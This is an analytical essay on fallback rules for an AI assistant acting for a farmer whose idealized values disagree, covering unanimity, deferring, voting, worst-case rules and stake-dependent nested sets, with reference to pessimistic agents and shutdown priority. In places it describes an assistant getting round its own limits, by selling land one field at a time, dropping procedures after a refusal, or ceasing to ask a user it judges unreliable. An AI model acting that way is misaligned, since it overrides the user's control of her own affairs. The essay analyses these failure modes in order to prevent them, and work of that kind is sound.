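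When the human has several utility functions, the robot can rule out a move only if another move dominates it. If the human never errs, no move dominates deferring to her, so the robot may always ask. But asking doesn't resolve the conflict between her utility functions. In the model, she approves the new action only if it is better overall than the status quo, and otherwise keeps the status quo. If "better overall" means better on every function, she will reject both vineyards, which is the same outcome as under inertia, except that the robot has asked her first.

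People often choose between options they cannot compare, but Benavoli and colleagues warn against forcing them to. They suppose that a person under pressure to choose combines her utility functions with weights that vary each time. The small vineyard has a positive total when P1's weight is above 20%, so if Mara's weight on P1 varies around 20%, she will accept the vineyard on some days and refuse it on others. An assistant that treats this variation as error may conclude that she is unreliable, and if it is also certain of what she wants, it will stop asking her. The remedy is to let her say that she can't compare the options, which the usual way of collecting preferences to train language models does not allow.

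A more basic difficulty is that the idealizations were supposed to improve the present Mara's judgment. If she wrongly believes that the tax office has cancelled her debt, asking her whether to pay will only repeat the mistake, just as asking Fred would get him the empty box. The assistant can correct her about the debt before it asks. But when the procedures disagree about ends, it doesn't know which answer would correct her, so asking lets her unidealized judgment break the tie.

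That may still be the right thing to do. The farm is hers whether or not she is the best judge of what to do with it. Yudkowsky also suspects that people can answer some questions about what to care about only by deciding. If he is right, her choice is more than a poor estimate of what a wiser Mara has already worked out.

Asking Mara works badly if she is unconscious or the barn is on fire. It also gives the assistant influence over what she considers. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the robot proposes whatever the human is most likely to approve. If the robot knows exactly what the human wants and she never errs, she will approve any improvement on the status quo, so the robot has no reason to look for the best one.

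### Allowing whatever the procedures do not rule out

A much more permissive rule, which decision theorists call *maximality*, allows any undominated option. A narrower rule, *E-admissibility*, which goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows only options that at least one procedure ranks first. Both rules use each procedure's ranking of the options, but neither requires comparing scores between procedures.

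Under maximality, the assistant may plant either vineyard or do nothing. Levi's rule excludes the small vineyard because it ranks first under neither procedure. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, says the main fault of maximality is that it can permit an option that is not best by any admissible standard. The fault is clear here because a lottery with a 30% chance of planting the large vineyard ranks above the small vineyard under both procedures, scoring +3 under P1 and −0.3 under P4.

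Suppose Mara can carry out only one plan from her original list. Given the favourites described earlier, Levi's rule lets the assistant pay the tax bill, insulate the house, end livestock farming or even sell her home. It rules out the reserve, the holiday lets and doing nothing, because no procedure ranks any of them first.

Philosophers have tested this kind of permission on a hard case, the long-run effects of charity. The problem is called *cluelessness*. Any action has consequences that continue long after anyone can foresee them. Mogensen gives the example of Johann Kühberger, a priest who reportedly said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) describes why unknown effects like this probably won't cancel out exactly, and why the remainder will probably matter more than the effects we can assess.

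Mogensen compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation can buy and distribute a bed net for about $4.50, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a critically ill child's wish. Indirect effects make the choice between them harder. Drawing on work by Hilary Greaves, Mogensen notes that saving lives might raise or lower the future population, and that it is hard to say whether a larger population would be good. On his view, such evidence doesn't justify a single probability for each outcome, so a reasonable donor might have a set of probability functions. If some of them favour the nets and others the wishes, maximality permits either donation.

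The foreseeable benefits then matter little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the nets are better by 1 unit in the short run, and their long-run advantage is anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, depending on the probability function. Their total advantage then ranges from −999 to +1,001. If the short-run advantage were ten times as large, the total would range from −990 to +1,010, and the donor could still give to either charity.

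Anthony DiGiovanni has defended a similar view in a series of online posts, partly because people are unaware of many of the consequences that could matter. The essay *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, written in reply, rejects maximality as the only test, partly because a slight shift in the boundary of the set can turn a clear preference into none, although nobody can say exactly where the boundary should be. It suggests rules that change more gradually, such as comparing the midpoints of the options' ranges. The large vineyard's scores run from −1 to 10, with a midpoint of 4.5, so this rule favors planting it.

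A commenter on the essay objects that the midpoint rule's ranking of two options can reverse when the same background events are added to both. The essay's author gives an example with four admissible probability functions.

| Prospect | Expected values | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Background events | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
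| A with the background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with the background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint when the options are evaluated on their own, but B has the higher midpoint once the background is included, even though the background is the same for both. The author replies that this reversal might reflect a real disagreement about what such comparisons should depend on. That reply is hard to accept in the case of Mara's assistant, because its choice between two plans for the barns should not depend on a road that the council will build either way.

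Another commenter defends maximality by arguing that each function in the set is one admissible way to represent the evidence, so it doesn't matter how many functions fall on each side or whether one is an outlier. If some functions are more plausible than others, one should start with those, since adding more can only remove preferences. DiGiovanni doubts that people can locate the ends of the ranges well enough to compare midpoints.

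Maximality seems more reasonable for Mogensen's donor than for Mara's assistant. The donor is giving away their own money and may choose either of two decent charities. The assistant acts for someone else, and it is a poor reason to sell Mara's home that nothing rules out selling it. A wide set makes this worse, since maximality would permit about 94 of 100 options in the earlier model with ten unrelated procedures.

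### Counting endorsements

An assistant that thinks the number of endorsing procedures matters can act on any option that a large enough share of procedures endorses. Five of Mara's six procedures endorse paying the tax bill, so a threshold of five lets the assistant pay it even though P6 doesn't endorse doing so. With a threshold of four, the assistant may also insulate the house and end livestock farming.

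Ending livestock farming passes the count even though P4, the procedure closest to what Mara cares about now, rejects it. The rule gives P4's objection the same weight as any other, regardless of how strong it is or how well she would understand it. The count also doesn't explain why the threshold should be four or five.

Counting endorsements also gives near-duplicate procedures extra weight. Suppose the assistant requires two thirds of the procedures to agree, which means four out of six. It then replaces P6 with three versions of unlimited enhancement that differ only in technical details and endorse the same options as P6. Six of the eight procedures now endorse ending livestock farming, which passes with 75%. Only five endorse paying the tax bill, which fails with 62.5%, and the insulation fails with 50%. Under unanimity, the copies would make no difference, because they would veto the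 same options as P6. The assistant could give each family of procedures one vote, but it would have to decide which procedures belong to the same family.

High thresholds don't guarantee consistency if the assistant also uses them to switch between plans. Suppose one procedure ranks plans V, W, X, Y and Z in that order, with the status quo last. Each of five more procedures takes the previous ranking and moves its top option to the bottom. Five of the six procedures then rank Z above the status quo, five rank Y above Z, and so on up to V, but five also rank the status quo above V. An assistant that started at the status quo and switched whenever five procedures ranked another option higher would go through all five plans and return to the status quo.

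### Worst case and least regret

Rules that use scores can take account of how strongly each procedure supports or opposes an option. The *worst-case* rule picks the option whose lowest score across the procedures is highest. The *least-regret* rule compares each option's score with that of the best option available under each procedure, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Option | Lowest score | Shortfall under P1 | Shortfall under P4 | Largest shortfall |
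|---|---|---|---|---|
| large vineyard | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| small vineyard | −0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 8 |
| status quo | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The worst-case rule selects the status quo. The least-regret rule selects the large vineyard, because giving up P1's gain of 10 would be a much bigger shortfall than P4's loss of 1.

That comparison makes sense only if one unit under P1 means as much as one unit under P4. Multiplying all of P4's scores by the same positive number doesn't change how P4 ranks options or gambles, but it can change which option the rule picks. If we multiply them by 12, the largest shortfalls become 12, 8 and 10, and the rule picks the small vineyard. If we multiply them by 30, the largest shortfalls become 30, 15 and 10, and the rule picks the status quo, although the endorsed set is still empty.

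A common remedy is to rescale each value function so that its lowest option scores 0 and its highest scores 1. Both rules then choose the small vineyard. But rescaling treats P4's slight preference for the status quo as equal to P1's strong preference for the vines, which may be false.

Regret also depends on options that the rule would not select. Suppose the assistant could turn the farm into a museum, which scores −20 under P1 and +9 under P4. The museum's largest shortfall is 30, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the best available score under P4 to 9. The largest shortfall is then 10 for the large vineyard, 9.5 for the small one and 10 for the status quo, so the rule now selects the small vineyard.

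The worst-case rule adds little to inertia when scores measure gains over the status quo. If the endorsed set is empty, every option scores zero or less under some procedure, so no option's lowest score is above that of the status quo. An option can at most tie, as a tax bill does if it scores +10 under five procedures and zero under P6. The rule can give a different answer only if the assistant compares how good each situation is in absolute terms. Suppose the farm as it stands scores 4 under P1 and −10 under P2, and would score −2 and −3 without livestock. The lowest score would rise from −10 to −3, so the rule would end livestock farming even though the score under P1 would fall. The assistant needs a common zero point as well as a common unit to make this comparison.

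Gilboa and colleagues show how the worst-case rule can complete a unanimity ranking when people disagree about probabilities. They describe a decision-maker with two rankings. One contains only comparisons that she could convince others to accept. The other covers every pair of options and contains choices that nobody could convince her were wrong. Under standard conditions on each ranking, they prove that the first works by unanimity and the second by worst case, over the same set of probability distributions, exactly when two further conditions hold:

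- *Consistency*: when the unanimity ranking puts one option at least as high as another, the complete ranking does too.
- *Caution*: unless the unanimity ranking puts an uncertain option at least as high as a certain one, the complete ranking puts the certain one at least as high.

Gilboa and colleagues call Caution "quite extreme". If nothing is known about which state of the world is likely, it ranks a guaranteed payoff of zero above an option that gains 1 in every state but one and loses a tiny amount in that one.

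Their theorem also assumes that the decision-maker has a single utility function and is unsure only about the facts. They set aside people who know both dishes well but can't decide between steak and lobster, and Mara's idealized selves disagree in much the same way. For her, the counterpart of an option whose outcome is certain is one that scores the same under every procedure. The status quo scores the same only because the assistant measures every other option against it. The theorem therefore shows that deciding by caution when the selves aren't unanimous is a coherent policy, but not that the most cautious self has any special claim to decide.

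*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) studies a milder completion, which scores an option as α times its worst value plus (1 − α) times its best. The large vineyard then scores 10 − 11α, so the assistant plants it unless α is above 10/11, or about 0.91. In place of Caution, Frick and colleagues require only that one option rank above another when it has both more security and more potential.

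Choices alone may not reveal how cautious an agent is. Suppose a bet pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who puts the event's probability between 1/3 and 2/3 and considers only the worst case will value the bet at $1/3. Someone who puts the probability between 1/6 and 5/6, and gives the worst case three quarters of the weight and the best case one quarter, will value it the same. An assistant with a wide set and moderate caution can therefore look the same as one with a narrow set and extreme caution, unless it also reports which comparisons were unanimous.

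Using the worst case to decide when there is no unanimous view can cause trouble over time. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, imagine climate experts who follow a unanimous view when they have one and the most pessimistic expert when they do not. In a simple version, the experts agree that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has a 1/3 chance of being low, but their estimates of the chance that it is medium range from 1/6 to 1/2. Policy F succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, and policy G succeeds if it is medium or high. Every expert gives G a 2/3 chance of success, while F's chance could be as low as 1/2, so they choose G.

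If they then learn that sensitivity is not high, they wish they had chosen F, because F's chance of success is at least 0.4 and G's could be as low as 1/3. If they learn that it is high, both policies succeed. They chose G even though they knew that neither finding would make them prefer it. Bastianello and colleagues remove this inconsistency by enlarging the group of experts with vetoes. A larger group is more likely to disagree, so it can rank fewer pairs of policies unanimously.

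Both score-based rules also ignore how credible each procedure is. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines *fanaticism* as the case in which some theories, even improbable ones, determine the whole ranking whatever the others imply, and notes that the worst-case rule can ignore probabilities in this way. If P6 gave the large vineyard a score of −1,000,000, that score would decide the result under both the worst-case and least-regret rules, whether P6 had a 90% or a 1% chance of deserving to be counted.

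### Bargaining and voting among idealized selves

One could instead treat the idealized selves as parties with competing interests. The best-known bargaining rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the status quo. The selves' scores don't need a common scale, because multiplying one self's scores by 12 multiplies every product by 12 and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged.

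But Nash's rule applies only to outcomes that leave every party at least as well off as the status quo. When nothing on the menu has everyone's endorsement, the parties have nothing to bargain over and the status quo remains. Bargaining is more useful for choosing within an endorsed set. In the earlier lotteries between the holiday lets and the reserve, P4 and P3 both endorsed any chance of the lets between 1/4 and 2/3, and under Nash's rule they would settle on a chance of about 46%.

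Voting produces a result unless there is a tie, but the result depends heavily on the method. If each of Mara's six selves votes for its favourite, selling up wins with three votes. If each votes for every option it endorses, paying the tax bill wins with five. In a direct vote between the two, P1, P2 and P4 choose paying the bill and P3, P5 and P6 choose selling up, so the vote is tied.

The selves could vote on which method to use, but that vote would presumably tie too, with P1, P2 and P4 backing the method that leads to paying the bill and the other three backing the one that leads to selling the farm. Carlsmith's club has the same problem when its members disagree about voting systems and try to vote on them. Whoever chooses the voting rule in effect chooses between two futures for Mara, and the admissible set was supposed to avoid that choice.

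Yudkowsky also opposed deciding for humanity by simple majority vote. In his scheme, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. But comparing the strength of preferences across different idealized selves brings back the problem of finding a common scale.

Some voting rules have identifiable defects, so they are not all equally arbitrary. Voting for favourites, for example, does not count the fact that three selves reject the sale. Mara could also choose a rule herself, before anyone knows which option it would favour. That would give the result some authority, but the authority would come from her rather than from her idealized selves.

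### A floor that does not depend on extrapolation

The last approach is to fix some limits in advance and keep them whatever the idealized selves want. *Position*, the 2026 paper that objected to extrapolated wishes as a target, proposes that AI systems aim for competence while respecting a "non-negotiable floor" of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they may not trade for better results. A system may draft a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but may not invent a testimonial. Nor may it deceive people for their own good, even if false confidence would help them stick to a treatment. If no action satisfies all the constraints, the system refuses.

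For Mara's assistant, such a floor would rule out forging receipts to reduce her tax bill, even if all six procedures endorsed it. Unlike the other rules here, it can therefore protect her against errors that the procedures share. But it does little to help when the endorsed set is empty, because all six options on her list are lawful and the assistant can carry out any of them honestly. *Position* treats lawfulness mainly as a ban on helping people break or evade the law, so it does not clearly require the assistant to pay the bill either. Where people's goals conflict, *Position* leaves the choice among the remaining options to legitimate trade-offs between values, so the assistant still needs another rule to make that trade-off.

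A floor could also include positive duties, such as paying debts on time. That would save Mara's farm from P6's indifference, but someone would have to defend each duty. *Position* tries to ground its constraints in external tests, such as whether a system's forecasts come true and whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. But it also describes the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. That sounds much like an idealization, so the floor may still depend on a modest one.

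Constraints also have to be clear enough to follow. Benavoli and colleagues argue for giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over a robot's other tasks. A large bonus for obeying would not be enough, because a robot that gets 100 points for obeying and 1 point for each task does better by ignoring the instruction when it has 101 tasks left. Absolute priority works well here because "shut down" is easy to interpret. "Do not kill" is harder, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone, and a robot that took the rule literally could never drive.

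| Fallback rule | What it needs | Result in the examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | a clear default | no vineyard; bill unpaid | a bad default persists |
| Stop and ask | a person who can answer in time | whatever Mara decides | relies on the judgment that idealization was meant to improve |
| Any undominated option | each procedure's ranking | either vineyard or neither | a wide set permits almost anything |
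| Any option that some procedure ranks first | each procedure's ranking | large vineyard or none; for the farm, even a sale | one procedure can license a drastic step |
| Supermajority | a threshold and a way to count procedures | five of six: pay the bill; four of six: also insulate and end livestock farming | rewards near-duplicates |
| Worst case | scores, and a common scale if it is to differ from inertia | no vineyard | the most pessimistic procedure decides |
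| Least regret | scores on a common scale | large vineyard | changes with the scale and the menu |
| Nash bargaining | scores for each procedure | no vineyard | nothing to choose from when the endorsed set is empty |
| Voting | a voting method | sell up, pay the bill or a tie | the method decides the result |
| Fixed floor | constraints that people can defend and apply | all six of Mara's options remain | does not choose among permitted options |

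## Letting credibility and stakes set the width

A fallback rule applies only after the procedures in an admissible set have failed to endorse any option in common. An agent can also rank the procedures by credibility instead of committing to one set in advance. It can then require only the most credible procedures to agree on a minor act, and many more to agree on a drastic one.

Mara's assistant has already roughly ranked the procedures by the chance it gave each of belonging in the admissible set. P1 comes first, followed by P2 and P4 together, then P3, then P5, then P6. Admitting them in that order produces five *nested sets*, each containing the one before.

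| Procedures in the set | Options that all of them endorse |
|---|---|
| P1 | tax bill, insulation, reserve, holiday lets |
| P1, P2, P4 | tax bill, insulation |
| P1 to P4 | tax bill, insulation |
| P1 to P5 | tax bill |
| P1 to P6 | none |

Every set that extends no further than P5 endorses the tax bill. Sets of up to four procedures endorse the insulation, and only the set containing P1 alone endorses the reserve and the lets. P1, the procedure at the centre, belongs to all five sets, so no set can endorse an option that P1 rejects, which rules out ending livestock farming and selling up. P6 affects only decisions that call for the widest set.

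### Dropping unreliable estimates

Gärdenfors and Sahlin, in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982), rank probability assignments in this way, by their reliability. A person considering several assignments drops those whose reliability is below a threshold, then applies the worst-case rule to the options' expected utilities under the rest.

Suppose planting early gains Mara 4 if there is no late frost and loses her 6 if there is. If the chance of frost is p, planting early is worth 4 − 10p compared with waiting. A weather service puts p at 10%, a neighbour at 20% and an old almanac at 60%. If Mara keeps all three estimates, the worst case is −2 and she waits. If she drops the almanac as unreliable, the worst case is +2 and she plants.

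Lowering the threshold adds estimates and never removes any, so the sets produced by different thresholds are nested. The right threshold depends on how much *epistemic risk* the person will accept, which is the risk of excluding the correct assignment.

An assistant could apply the same method to idealizations by dropping the least credible procedures. If scores measure gains over the status quo, an option's lowest score is positive exactly when all the remaining procedures endorse it. The assistant would then pick an endorsed option if there was one. But it would need a common scale to choose between two endorsed options. Mara doesn't have this problem with the frost, because nobody disagrees with her about what a good harvest is worth.

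### Requiring more agreement when more is at stake

The decision theorist Brian Hill ties the size of the set to the stakes of the decision. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) describes a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat about how likely the fumes are to reach the maize, but the governor thinks that "at most 1 in 100,000" fairly represents their opinions, and approves the factory. The project is then cancelled, and someone else proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is as likely to reach the neighbouring fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor hesitates to rely on the same estimate.

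Hill does not regard this as a change of belief. The governor's limited confidence in the estimate was enough for the factory but is not enough for the modified maize.

In an exact version of the example, an urn holds a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet pays $10,000 if the governor draws a blue ball and costs $1 million if he draws a red one. A large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. If he trusts the advisers' estimate for the small bet, he gains at least $9,989.90 on average. If he relies only on what he knows for certain for the large bet, he could lose up to $100,000 on average. He therefore accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. He could not make both choices if he judged the bets by the worst case over one fixed set of probabilities.

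*Confidence in preferences* (Hill 2012) gives a similar model for values, which is closer to Mara's case. Someone might be confident about sacrificing one life to save a hundred, less confident about sacrificing one to save five, and quite unsure whether to sacrifice a gifted musician or a talented economist. Hill represents this with nested sets of rankings of all the options. The larger the set that agrees on a preference, the more confidence the person has in it.

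Each decision has a level of importance i, and a function D assigns a set of rankings D(i) to each level. If j is at least as important as i, then D(i) ⊆ D(j). From a menu S, the person may choose

c(S, i) = {x in S : x is at least as good as every y in S, on every ranking in D(i)}.

Hill calls D the *cautiousness coefficient*. Two people with the same nested sets can differ in D if one is more willing to make important decisions without much confidence.

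Hill proves that a pattern of choices fits this model if and only if it meets three conditions:

- an option that is permissible on a menu stays permissible on any shorter menu that includes it
- if x and y are on one menu, where x is permissible, and y is permissible on a second menu, then x is permissible on the two menus combined
- an option that is permissible in an important decision stays permissible when the same menu comes up in a less important one

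The last condition is the shrinkage result in reverse, since less important decisions use narrower sets, and narrowing a set can only add options.

We can apply the model to Mara's farm by letting each menu contain one option and the status quo, and still requiring every procedure to strictly prefer the option. The assistant decides beforehand that insulating the house needs the agreement of P1 to P4 and that selling the farm needs the agreement of all six. P1 to P4 endorse the insulation, so it goes ahead.

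Suppose a developer offers three times what the farm is worth. P1 to P4 endorse accepting, but P5 and P6 reject the offer because the developer would pave the fields. An assistant that always used P1 to P4 would sell the farm, and one that always used all six procedures would leave the house uninsulated. An assistant that varied the width with the stakes would insulate the house and keep the farm.

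When no option passes, Hill treats this as a reason to defer the decision to somebody else or to a later time. A secretary, for example, handles many matters alone but leaves some for her boss, and an English judge has to give a verdict but can declare a difficult case fit for appeal. The assistant could similarly take the developer's offer to Mara. If deferral is impossible, Hill's rule is to choose the option one is most confident in, which means moving to smaller sets until an option passes.

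### Covering a share of belief

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealized AI agent that learns to collect reward. The agent assigns probabilities to many *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and reward that follow each action, and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models. A higher β admits more models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

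Such an agent tends to avoid anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, who could be a human or a policy the designers know to be safe. Before each action, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and estimates how much reward the mentor would collect. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

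Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's actual policy is among its mentor-models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that in the long run the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of asking the mentor falls towards zero.

They also prove that, for any event a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory, an agent with a high enough β will probably never cause that event for the first time, although the mentor might. The designers don't need to describe the event or even know that it is dangerous.

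The proof pairs the true world-model with a pessimistic one that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can favour the true model over the pessimistic one. If β is high enough to keep the pessimistic model in the set, that model alone makes the worst-case value of causing the event zero, so the agent picks something else or asks the mentor.

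If w is the agent's initial belief in the twin, the chance that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number. The 1% of belief left out may contain the one model whose inclusion would have prevented the disaster. A 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999.

Nobody could run this idealized agent in a complex environment, and the performance results give no upper bound on how long it takes to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

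Their set contains world-models rather than idealizations. World-models make different predictions about what will happen, so experience can count against the wrong ones. Cohen and Hutter prove that the models in the agent's set eventually predict the results of its own behaviour accurately, so it can stop asking for help. But Mara's assistant could watch the farm for decades without seeing any evidence that P5 is right about what she should want and P4 is wrong, so it might have to keep asking her forever.

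An assistant that borrowed the β rule would also need to take care over what counts as one procedure. Suppose it gives P1 30% of its belief, P2 25%, P4 20%, P3 15%, P5 7% and P6 3%. If β is 80%, it needs P1 to P4, which cover 90% and all endorse both the tax bill and the insulation. But P3, long argument with others, could take place in many orders. If the assistant splits P3 into ten versions with 1.5% each, every version ranks below P5. P1, P2, P4 and P5 now cover 82%, so P3 is left out even though its versions still total 15%, and the insulation drops out because P5 doesn't endorse it. Ranking whole families of procedures would prevent this.

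### Counting a distant "no" more than a distant "yes"

Yudkowsky's rules for distant selves also amount to using different widths. A distant self can warn against an act more easily than it can call for one, as in his cheesecake example. He wants much higher standards of predictability and agreement before an AI does a specific positive thing that people today can't understand.

Under plain unanimity, any procedure that fails to endorse an option vetoes it, so the same procedures both approve and block options. An assistant can separate these roles by using an inner set and an outer set. Every procedure in the inner set must rank the option above the status quo, while those in the outer set only have to rank it no lower.

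If the inner set is P1 to P4 and the outer set is all six procedures, the assistant can pay the tax bill, because P6 is merely indifferent to it. It can insulate the house only if P5 and P6 are also indifferent to that. Adding a procedure to either set can still only remove options, but moving one from the inner set to the outer set can restore them.

Yudkowsky's rule is that steering people into a narrow range of futures takes more consensus than keeping them out of such a range. He gives no numbers, but for Mara the widths might look like this.

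| Kind of act | Example | Who must endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a narrow range of futures | stopping a contractor who is about to fell the wrong oak | P1 |
| Improving things while leaving most futures open | insulating the house | P1 to P4 |
| Steering into a narrow range of futures | selling the farm to the developer | P1 to P6 |

Yudkowsky's version goes further than the table because he would let very distant selves warn of a narrow danger. P5 alone might then be enough to save the oak, which is impossible with nested sets that all contain P1.

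One could abuse the distinction by describing an ambitious act as prevention, for example by saying that ending livestock farming "prevents" Mara from keeping animals in sheds. The best defence is to look at how many futures the act closes off. If the assistant stops the contractor, Mara can still have the oak felled next week, but ending livestock farming closes off every future in which she keeps the herd, so it needs wide agreement however the assistant describes it.

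### Who measures the stakes?

In the 2013 model, Hill measures an act's stakes by its worst possible consequence. In the 2012 model, Hill takes the importance of each decision as given and requires only that decisions can be ranked by it. For example, the same recycling policy is more important for a country than for a household, and a young academic can take more risks in an in-house seminar than at a conference where potential employers may be listening. Some decisions are hard to rank, such as those about talks at two departments where the academic hopes to get a job. Hill shows that the model can allow such gaps if it also allows gaps in the ranking of preferences by plausibility.

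Idealized selves may disagree about the stakes as much as about the options. P4 might see the livestock as a matter of income, while P2, who is vividly acquainted with the animals, sees hundreds of lives. P6 might think nothing on the farm matters except the position of a mirror. If the assistant always adopts the highest stakes rating anyone gives, P6 can demand the widest set for moving the mirror and then veto the move. If the assistant ignores P6's ratings, it has already decided how much weight to give P6.

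The assistant can reduce this circularity by starting at the centre and working outward. It uses P1 to rate the stakes and finds the set that this rating calls for. It then rates the stakes with each procedure it has just added, and widens the set again if any of them gives a higher rating. The set can only grow, so the process must stop. For the insulation, suppose P1's rating calls for P1 to P4, and none of the other three gives a higher rating. The process then stops without using P6. For the livestock, P1's rating might also call for P1 to P4, but P2's higher rating would bring in all six.

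This does not protect Mara if P6 alone has noticed something terrible about the insulation. The assistant can supplement the ratings with signs of high stakes that don't depend much on anyone's values, such as whether an act is irreversible and how much of the farm it affects. Some dangers won't show these signs either, but the assistant can write the signs down beforehand and Mara can check them.

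The width also depends on whether the stakes are those of the act or of the whole decision. Paying the tax bill costs a modest sum, but Mara could lose the farm if she leaves it unpaid. For a menu whose options differ in importance, Hill suggests that one possibility is to use the highest level on the menu. Paying the bill would then need endorsement from all six procedures, and under strict endorsement P6's indifference would block it. The danger of not paying would therefore make paying harder to justify. Setting the width by the act's own worst consequence avoids this, because paying would need endorsement only from P1 to P4.

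### Who ranks the procedures?

Unanimity was attractive because people could accept its results without agreeing on which procedure was best. Ranking the procedures by credibility brings back much of that dispute. If P6 were at the centre, the assistant would be free to end livestock farming whenever it considered the stakes low.

The best reply is that a fixed admissible set already contains such a ranking, with only two ranks, in and out. Nested sets replace one sharp boundary with several, and they do not require exact probabilities. Many mistakes in the ranking make no difference. For example, swapping P3 and P4 leaves the set of four unchanged, but swapping P4 and P5 matters because P1, P2, P3 and P5 jointly endorse only the tax bill.

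If two advisers rank the procedures differently, the assistant can combine their sets at each level. Suppose one adviser would consult P1 to P4 about the insulation and the other would consult P1, P2, P4 and P5. The assistant then consults all five. The combined sets are still nested, and the advisers don't have to agree about P3 and P5. But the procedures consulted no longer all endorse the insulation, and every further adviser can widen the sets again, so the original problem recurs in the choice of advisers.

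Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, develops a less blunt way to combine experts' confidence in their beliefs. It respects agreements the experts could reach by compromise and allows for some experts knowing more about certain issues than others. An assistant might similarly give more weight to P2 on the treatment of animals and to P4 on what makes the house a home. But Hill's rule is about beliefs, and someone would have to show that idealized selves can have anything comparable to expertise.

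Mistakes about the centre are the most serious. A procedure wrongly placed at the edge affects only the biggest decisions, but one wrongly placed at the centre can block every improvement, whatever the stakes, and widening the set can't correct this. This is a reason to reserve the centre for procedures that hardly anyone disputes, even if they are unambitious.

### Selling the farm one field at a time

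If the width depends on the stakes, an agent can get around its own limits by splitting a large bet into small ones. The governor's large bet is the same as a thousand small bets on a single ball. He would refuse the large bet because it loses money on average in the worst case, but if he judged each small bet separately, he would accept all thousand, at a supposed value of almost $10 million.

Mara's assistant could make the same mistake with land. Suppose the farm has twenty equal fields, and any act that affects up to a tenth of the farm needs endorsement from only P1 to P4, while anything larger needs it from all six. The assistant could sell all twenty fields to the developer one at a time without ever needing endorsement from P5 or P6.

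With one fixed set, splitting an act is much less dangerous, because each step has to satisfy every procedure that would have judged the whole. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, similarly warns that agents that settle on a single probability whenever they have to decide must do so coherently, or a chain of decisions can add up to a sure loss. Nested sets give some protection because P1 belongs to all of them. Every approved step is an improvement by P1's standard, so no chain of steps can end below where it started by that standard, though it can still end lower by the standards of P5 or P6.

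The remedy is to keep a running total of the land sold. Two fields make up a tenth of the farm, so endorsement by P1 to P4 is enough for those sales. The third would bring the total to 15%, and the assistant would then need all six procedures to endorse the sale. If the assistant already plans to sell the other nineteen fields, it should use a wide set for the first sale too.

A running total needs limits. If it included every gate and gutter the assistant had repaired, the assistant would eventually need unanimous permission for even trivial repairs. The total should include only acts whose effects go in the same direction, and it should subtract any field that Mara buys back. Deciding which acts belong together takes judgement, and is easier before the first sale than after the tenth.

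### Narrowing the set after a refusal

When the six procedures endorse no option in common, an assistant may be tempted to drop some and try again. If it can drop any it likes, it can justify any of Mara's six options, because each is endorsed by at least one of the 63 non-empty sets of procedures. It could justify selling up, for example, by consulting only P3, P5 and P6.

A fixed ranking removes most of this freedom. The assistant can only move inward one set at a time, and must stop at the first set that endorses something. It starts with all six procedures and then moves to P1 to P5, a set that endorses only paying the tax bill, so it stops before reaching the reserve or the holiday lets.

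However, if the assistant always falls back on a smaller set of procedures after a refusal, the stakes no longer matter. A decision that is supposed to need the agreement of six procedures will go ahead whenever the first four agree. Hill allows the retreat only when the agent can't defer, but someone could exploit that exception. Suppose the developer wants an answer by Friday and the assistant can't reach Mara. P1 to P5 don't all endorse the sale, but P1 to P4 do. Hill's rule for forced choices would have the assistant sell, so the developer could get around P5 and P6 just by setting a deadline.

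The tax bill has a deadline too, but there moving inward gives the right answer, because Mara may lose her farm if the bill goes unpaid. She keeps the farm if the developer's offer lapses. A better rule would therefore allow moving inward only when inaction threatens the kind of lasting loss that the wide set was supposed to prevent. The assistant should settle that rule, the ranking and the widths before it looks at any verdicts, and tell Mara afterwards which procedure it overrode.
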